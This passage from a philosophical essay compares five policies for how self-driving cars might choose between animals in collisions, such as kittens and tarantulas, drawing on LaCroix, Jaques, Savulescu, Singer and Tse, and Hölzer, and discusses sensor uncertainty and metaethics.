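LaCroix's own objection is that researchers are using survey data in place of moral facts when they test machines. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data together with a way of scoring a system on it. If the data are photographs with the right labels attached, a system that scores 85 per cent has got 85 per cent of the labels right. Some researchers have used the Moral Machine's answers in the same way, and count a system as more ethical the more often it agrees with the respondents. But nobody has attached the right answers to the dilemmas, so the score measures only agreement with the respondents.

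LaCroix calls this a category mistake, because philosophers vary a dilemma until people's intuitions change, then try to explain the change. They don't use dilemmas to find out which option is right. Foot, for example, used her tram case to think about abortion rather than to decide what a tram driver should do.

This is a good objection to Takemoto's measure of the distance between language models and human respondents, if anyone reads that distance as a measure of how moral the models are. It is less convincing as a claim about every dilemma. It would be a mistake for a car to run over a kitten to save a leaf, and a test that caught this mistake would be worth having. But the scoring would have to be based on an argument about kittens and leaves rather than a count of votes.

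In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim and colleagues make a related point about logic. Consider this argument:

Premise: Most people would save the kitten.

Conclusion: Therefore, a car ought to save the kitten.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if it is true, because it contains an "ought" and the premise doesn't. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. An engineer could repair the argument by adding that machines ought to reflect people's actual preferences and values. Kim and colleagues reply that this premise is unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. If engineers filter the bad preferences out of the data, the machine's ethics come from whoever did the filtering. The Moral Machine's designers made such a choice when they left race out of their dilemmas.

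Someone could avoid the fallacy with a narrower premise. They could hold that vehicles on public roads ought to follow the public's preferences where reasonable people disagree and no victim has a claim that a majority must respect. This is a moral principle about who should decide, and it doesn't imply that the majority is right. But people disagree about whether a tarantula has such a claim, and the principle can't be applied until somebody has settled that question.

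### One driver's choice and a rule for a million cars

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." The Moral Machine asks people what a car should do in a single crash, but Jaques thinks the proper question is what the world would be like if every car did the same. Choosing a child over an elderly person may seem reasonable in one crash. If every car followed that rule, a supermarket car park would be safe for children but too dangerous for old people to shop there like anybody else.

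A fleet of cars that follows the majority also turns a slight preference into an absolute one, as the voting system did with the crab and the tarantula. If 60 per cent of drivers would save a hedgehog over a rat, a thousand drivers facing that choice would kill about 600 rats, but a thousand of these cars would kill 1,000. Engineers could make the cars choose at random, in the same proportions as drivers, but then the cars would often kill the animal that most people want to save. Jaques concedes that chance may be the fairest way to settle cases that come down to bad luck.

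Rules also change how people behave. Scientific American describes an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a car that must hit one of two cyclists aims for the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. That rule would give cyclists a reason not to wear helmets. Pet owners could respond to rules about animals in the same way. If cars spared cats with collars, people might put collars on strays, which would be harmless, but they might also do harm by letting their pets roam near busy roads.

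Jaques prefers to change the conditions that produce the choice, for instance with guardrails and clear sightlines at crossings. The equivalents for animals are fences and tunnels under roads, which protect hedgehogs and rats without anybody having to rank them.

Jaques's argument is stronger against a ranking of people than against a ranking of kittens and tarantulas. A rule that always favours the kitten will have little effect on tarantulas as a group, because a car will rarely meet both at once. The argument matters more where the lower-ranked animal is common on roads and cars apply the rule every night.

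### Keeping what survives reflection

Reflective equilibrium is a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and where the two conflict they revise one or the other until everything fits. Savulescu and colleagues adapt it to public policy under the name "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". It works roughly as follows:

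1. Researchers survey the public and screen the answers. They discard preferences that change with the wording or order of the questions, make sure that respondents understand the facts and have time to think, and compare what people say with what they do.
2. Where possible, small groups of citizens discuss the conflicts that the survey reveals.
3. Policymakers and experts compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. A preference that several theories support has a strong claim to shape policy. One that most reasonable theories reject has none, however popular it is.
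4. The resulting proposal goes through the ordinary democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues try this out on human victims, using three theories. Utilitarians want the best total outcome. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids trading some people's rights for other people's benefit. Contractualists, in the simple version used here, ask what people would choose if they didn't know which of the victims they would be. All three reject saving women before men, so Savulescu and colleagues discard that preference. They keep the preference for saving the larger group because it is popular and both utilitarians and contractualists support it.

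They don't apply the method to choices between animals, but it isn't hard to extend. A utilitarian would save the kitten because it has more to lose. A contractualist would probably agree if the people choosing had to imagine that they might be either animal, though Rawls's own choosers know that they will be human. Kantians are divided. Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly, while Regan argued that some animals have rights. The preference for the kitten therefore survives with decent support. None of these theories supports counting disgust at the spider, so disgust could not decide a closer case, such as a choice between a tarantula and a crab with as much to lose.

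Reflection doesn't reliably lead people to favour animals. Scientific American suggests that respondents might come to agree with the experts given time to think, but in the experiment with the clever chimpanzee, people who relied on logic favoured the human more. Savulescu and colleagues say that future generations may see putting humans before animals as a prejudice.

The method's weak point is the screening, which its inventors call laundering, because somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Discarding answers that depend on the order of the questions or correcting a false belief about venom requires no moral judgment, but discarding disgust does. A panel of spider experts might also treat affection for kittens as a bias, while a panel of cat owners might call it moral insight.

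Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair that tries to make the method more definite by using human rights to break ties. That could settle whether a car may favour the young, but it can't settle whether to save a cat or a spider. The book also reports that 81.6 per cent of participants in one experiment wanted to save the larger group when they could also choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary material and concluded that the book had probably reversed the figures, which would mean that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment.

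Savulescu later admitted, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide whether to revise a theory or an intuition when they conflict. The best available reply is for a panel to publish what it discarded and why, so that other people can point out any mistakes. Some researchers have built the procedure out of language models. Their system, described in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, works through 20 steps and records where intuition conflicts with principle and how it reached its judgement. They present it as a procedure that people can inspect and challenge, and do not claim that it finds moral truth.

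An open record doesn't remove the panel's power, and in close cases its membership may still decide the answer. But this policy does better than copying people's preferences when those preferences rest on factual mistakes, as they often do with spiders.

### Weighting animals by what they can feel and lose

Singer and the researcher Tse Yip Fai argue that AI ethics should include animals if animals matter morally and AI affects them. The field has mostly left animals out. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (2023), they report that none of the 77 courses on AI or computer ethics they reviewed discussed animals. Only seven of more than 200 papers and books did, and only one of 72 statements of principle, the Serbian government's.

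They think commercial pressure won't lead companies to protect all animals. A company whose car hits a cat or a dog damages its image, and a collision with a large animal damages the car and hurts the passengers. Nothing comparable happens when a car hits a pigeon or a frog. Left alone, companies will therefore protect the animals that people already love or fear colliding with. Weighting animals by the evidence about their minds would extend protection to a squirrel or a rat, which can suffer even if people don't care about it.

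Many people reject the moral view behind this policy, and an engineer who built it into a car would impose it on them. Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on moral theory alone can replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Singer's supporters can reply that leaving animals out also imposes a morality, and one that nobody voted for. That is true, but the fact that engineers can't stay neutral doesn't give them the authority to choose. A government could set the weights openly after a public debate, and voters and officials could then take the evidence about sentience into account.

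The fourth case raises a more awkward difficulty. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a kitten stands to lose the equivalent of 6.3 years of healthy human life. A passenger with 40 years left who faces a one-in-a-million risk of death loses, on average, about 21 minutes. The car should obviously swerve. But the same arithmetic tells it to go on swerving for the kitten until the passenger's risk of death reaches

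6.3 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. Hardly anyone would get into such a car. If the figures for animals are a hundred times too high, the limit falls to about one in 630, which is still far more than most people would accept for a stray kitten.

A defender of the policy could put a ceiling on the risk to people and use the weights only below it. This is sensible, and a utilitarian has a reason to agree, since the policy can't protect animals if nobody will buy the car. But the ceiling is based on what people will tolerate, or on a belief that a car should give its passenger special protection, rather than on the evidence about sentience. The policy therefore still depends partly on the public's preferences.

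Singer and Tse also compromise for practical reasons. They suggest starting with mid-sized vertebrates and then adding small ones. They expect a backlash if anyone includes invertebrates, which are much harder to detect and matter to few people. Tarantulas would therefore be left out at first, even though the policy is meant to protect animals that people overlook.

### Attending only to human safety

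Engineers could also decline to rank animals. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that a car facing a collision should brake and, by default, should not swerve. Swerving takes it towards people whom it may not have detected and who may not react as it predicts. UN rules for automated lane-keeping already allow swerving only under strict conditions. If the brakes have failed, a car that follows this advice stays in its lane, so in the first three cases it hits whichever animal is there.

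"Treating all animals alike" can mean giving them all the same weight or giving them no weight at all. Under the second meaning, a car on an empty road would not brake for a kitten even though braking would do no harm, which is very hard to defend. It is more reasonable to give every animal the same modest weight, so that the car brakes for any of them when it is safe to do so.

Deciding when it is safe to brake hard for an animal still requires weighing harm to people against harm to animals. Braking hard with another vehicle behind always carries some risk of a rear-end crash. If any risk to a person outweighs any harm to an animal, the car can never brake hard for an animal when another vehicle is behind it. If some risks are small enough to accept, someone has to decide how much risk to people is acceptable to save a kitten.

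The results would also be unequal. The lidar in the earlier example detects a kitten in time to stop and a tarantula too late, even if no one intends this. Hölzer observes that sensors, training data and algorithms can all produce unequal treatment, and that better engineering can reduce some of these effects but not remove them. Hölzer is writing about children, who are harder to detect than adults, and concludes that policymakers must decide how much inequality to accept. Defenders of the policy can say the same about spiders. Failing to detect a tarantula is different from aiming at one, which a car following this policy never does.

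### Letting the owner choose

A free society usually lets people disagree about animals. A Jain, whose religion forbids harming even small creatures, might want a car that drives slowly at dusk to avoid killing moths. Bendel used a similar argument to defend vacuum cleaners that suck up spiders. The argument is stronger for choices between animals than for choices between people, because a setting that favours cats over rats doesn't make any pedestrian less safe.

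People choose differently as buyers and as citizens. Savulescu and colleagues describe research by members of the Moral Machine team in which 76 per cent of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. Yet they rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 out of 100 if it would protect them and their families, and at 19 if it would sacrifice them. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the market should not decide. Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics* likewise argues that only regulation requiring impartiality can prevent a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off.

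A selfish setting can harm other people's pets and wildlife. Some drivers went out of their way to crush Rober's rubber tarantula, and a few owners would presumably pay for a car that did it for them. The law could prevent that by setting a minimum standard of protection for every car and letting owners choose only stricter settings. This would allow the Jain's slower car but ban one that steers towards spiders.

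This compromise works for private cars, but a robotaxi's owner is a company with thousands of vehicles, not the passenger. Letting the owner choose brings back the commercial incentives that Singer and Tse complain about.

### The five policies compared

The table assumes that the car can identify the animals correctly and that the human-safety policy takes its strict form.

| Policy | Stray kitten or common tarantula | Stray cat or pet cat | Rare tarantula or common cat | Tiny risk to the passenger or certain death of a kitten |
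|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the public | Saves the kitten | Probably saves the pet | Probably saves the cat | Unknown, since the Moral Machine makes every death certain |
| Keep what survives reflection | Saves the kitten | Saves the pet, because of its owner's grief | Depends on how much the panel values the species | Probably takes the risk |
| Weight by what animals can feel and lose | Saves the kitten | Saves the pet, which probably has longer to live and an owner who would grieve | Saves the cat | Takes the risk |
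| Attend only to human safety | Stays in its lane | Stays in its lane | Stays in its lane | Protects the passenger |
| Let the owner choose | Usually saves the kitten | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner |

Choosing between a kitten and a tarantula is a poor test of the policies, because nearly all of them favor the kitten. Their results differ more when the tarantula is rare. Weighting by sentience ignores rarity unless losing the species would harm other sentient beings, so a machine following that policy would sacrifice the last breeding female of a species to save one of several hundred million cats. Someone who finds that intolerable has a reason to prefer reflection, which at least lets a panel consider the value of a species.

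### What it means for a ranking to be correct

Anyone who proposes to correct the public's ranking assumes that it can be wrong. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, a ranking is correct if it fits those truths, and everyone could be mistaken about how much spiders matter, just as everyone could be mistaken about how they breathe. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist.

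LaCroix considers how an anti-realist might defend the Moral Machine. If there are no moral facts to discover, what people find acceptable may be the best thing a machine can learn. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it doesn't answer the criticism that researchers tend to present a measure of acceptability as though it were a measure of ethics.

The anti-realist's conclusion is also too hasty, because people can be mistaken by their own standards even if values come from human attitudes. A man who wants the tarantula dead because he thinks it could kill a child will change his mind when he learns that it can't. A woman who says that only suffering matters but ignores evidence that spiders suffer is inconsistent. An anti-realist can therefore call a ranking correct if people would still hold it once they had the facts right and their attitudes were consistent. The first answer somebody clicks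 on a website may be very different from that ranking.

Both views discount preferences that rest on false beliefs, and both give people a reason to remove contradictions. Their supporters will usually use the same methods too, because realists have no instrument for detecting moral truths and must also rely on considered judgements. Handing the question to specialists doesn't remove this reliance on judgement. Kim and colleagues discuss a system that learned from the intuitions of professional ethicists, and object that nobody can check whether the ethicists are right without already knowing the correct principles.

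Realists and anti-realists disagree about preferences that remain after every correction. The citizens of an imaginary country might know everything about spiders, hold perfectly consistent attitudes, and still want cars to hit a spider rather than a crab with just as much to lose, because they find spiders vile. A realist can say that the whole country is wrong, while an anti-realist can dislike the ranking but cannot say that the citizens have missed a moral fact.

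Even if the realist engineer in that country were right about spiders, that would not entitle the engineer to overrule everybody else on the public roads. Realists can favour letting the public decide, and anti-realists can campaign to change the public's mind, so we could settle the metaethics and still not know which of the five policies to choose.

### Uncertain labels and ordinary driving

Two of the four cases depend on facts that a car is unlikely to have. A cat's collar is about a centimetre wide, so at 30 metres it covers less than one pixel in the camera described earlier. A tarantula at that distance is nine pixels wide, too few to tell a Gooty sapphire from a more common species. The car will therefore rarely be able to follow a panel's instructions on pets versus strays, or rare spiders versus cats, however carefully the panel weighs them.

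Uncertainty also has odd effects when one animal ranks far above another. If a kitten has about 50 times as much to lose as a tarantula, a car that minimises expected loss should hit a definite tarantula to avoid a shape with a 3 per cent chance of being a kitten. If the shape is otherwise a plastic bag, then in 100 such cases the car will, on average, kill 97 tarantulas to avoid bags and three to avoid kittens. Each decision is right given the evidence, but a tarantula's chances of survival depend mostly on how well the car recognises bags.

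Mistakes about people are far worse. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. LaCroix recounts that its software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object. A system that can't consistently classify an adult as a person should not be relied on to tell a cat from a small child. Whichever policy engineers choose for animals, the car should treat an uncertain shape as a possible child.

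Defenders and critics of driving dilemmas also disagree about how much such rare events matter. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that an event very unlikely for one car is likely across a fleet. If a car met a true dilemma once in 10,000 years of use, a million cars would meet about two a week. But a World Economic Forum article (2018) argues that solutions to extreme cases help little with everyday ones, where it is very uncertain who will be affected and how much. Lin told Scientific American that the core problem will come up "many times a day", though not as a spectacular crash. Any choice of speed, for example, involves a trade-off between people's time and people's safety.

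For animals, these everyday choices probably matter most. Driving a kilometre at 30 km/h takes 48 seconds longer than at 50 km/h. Suppose that slowing down would save every tarantula in the car's path, and count each second of one passenger's delay as a second of life lost, which overstates the harm. Slowing down is then worthwhile, at the earlier figure of 0.125 years per tarantula, if the car would otherwise kill more than one tarantula every 82,000 kilometres. If that figure is a hundred times too high, the threshold is one every 820 kilometres.

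At the lower figure, few roads have enough tarantulas to justify slowing down all year. Some may have enough on autumn evenings, when the males look for mates. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, the authorities close some roads when tens of millions of crabs migrate. Closing a road, or slowing down on it for a few weeks, would also protect any kitten that wandered onto it.
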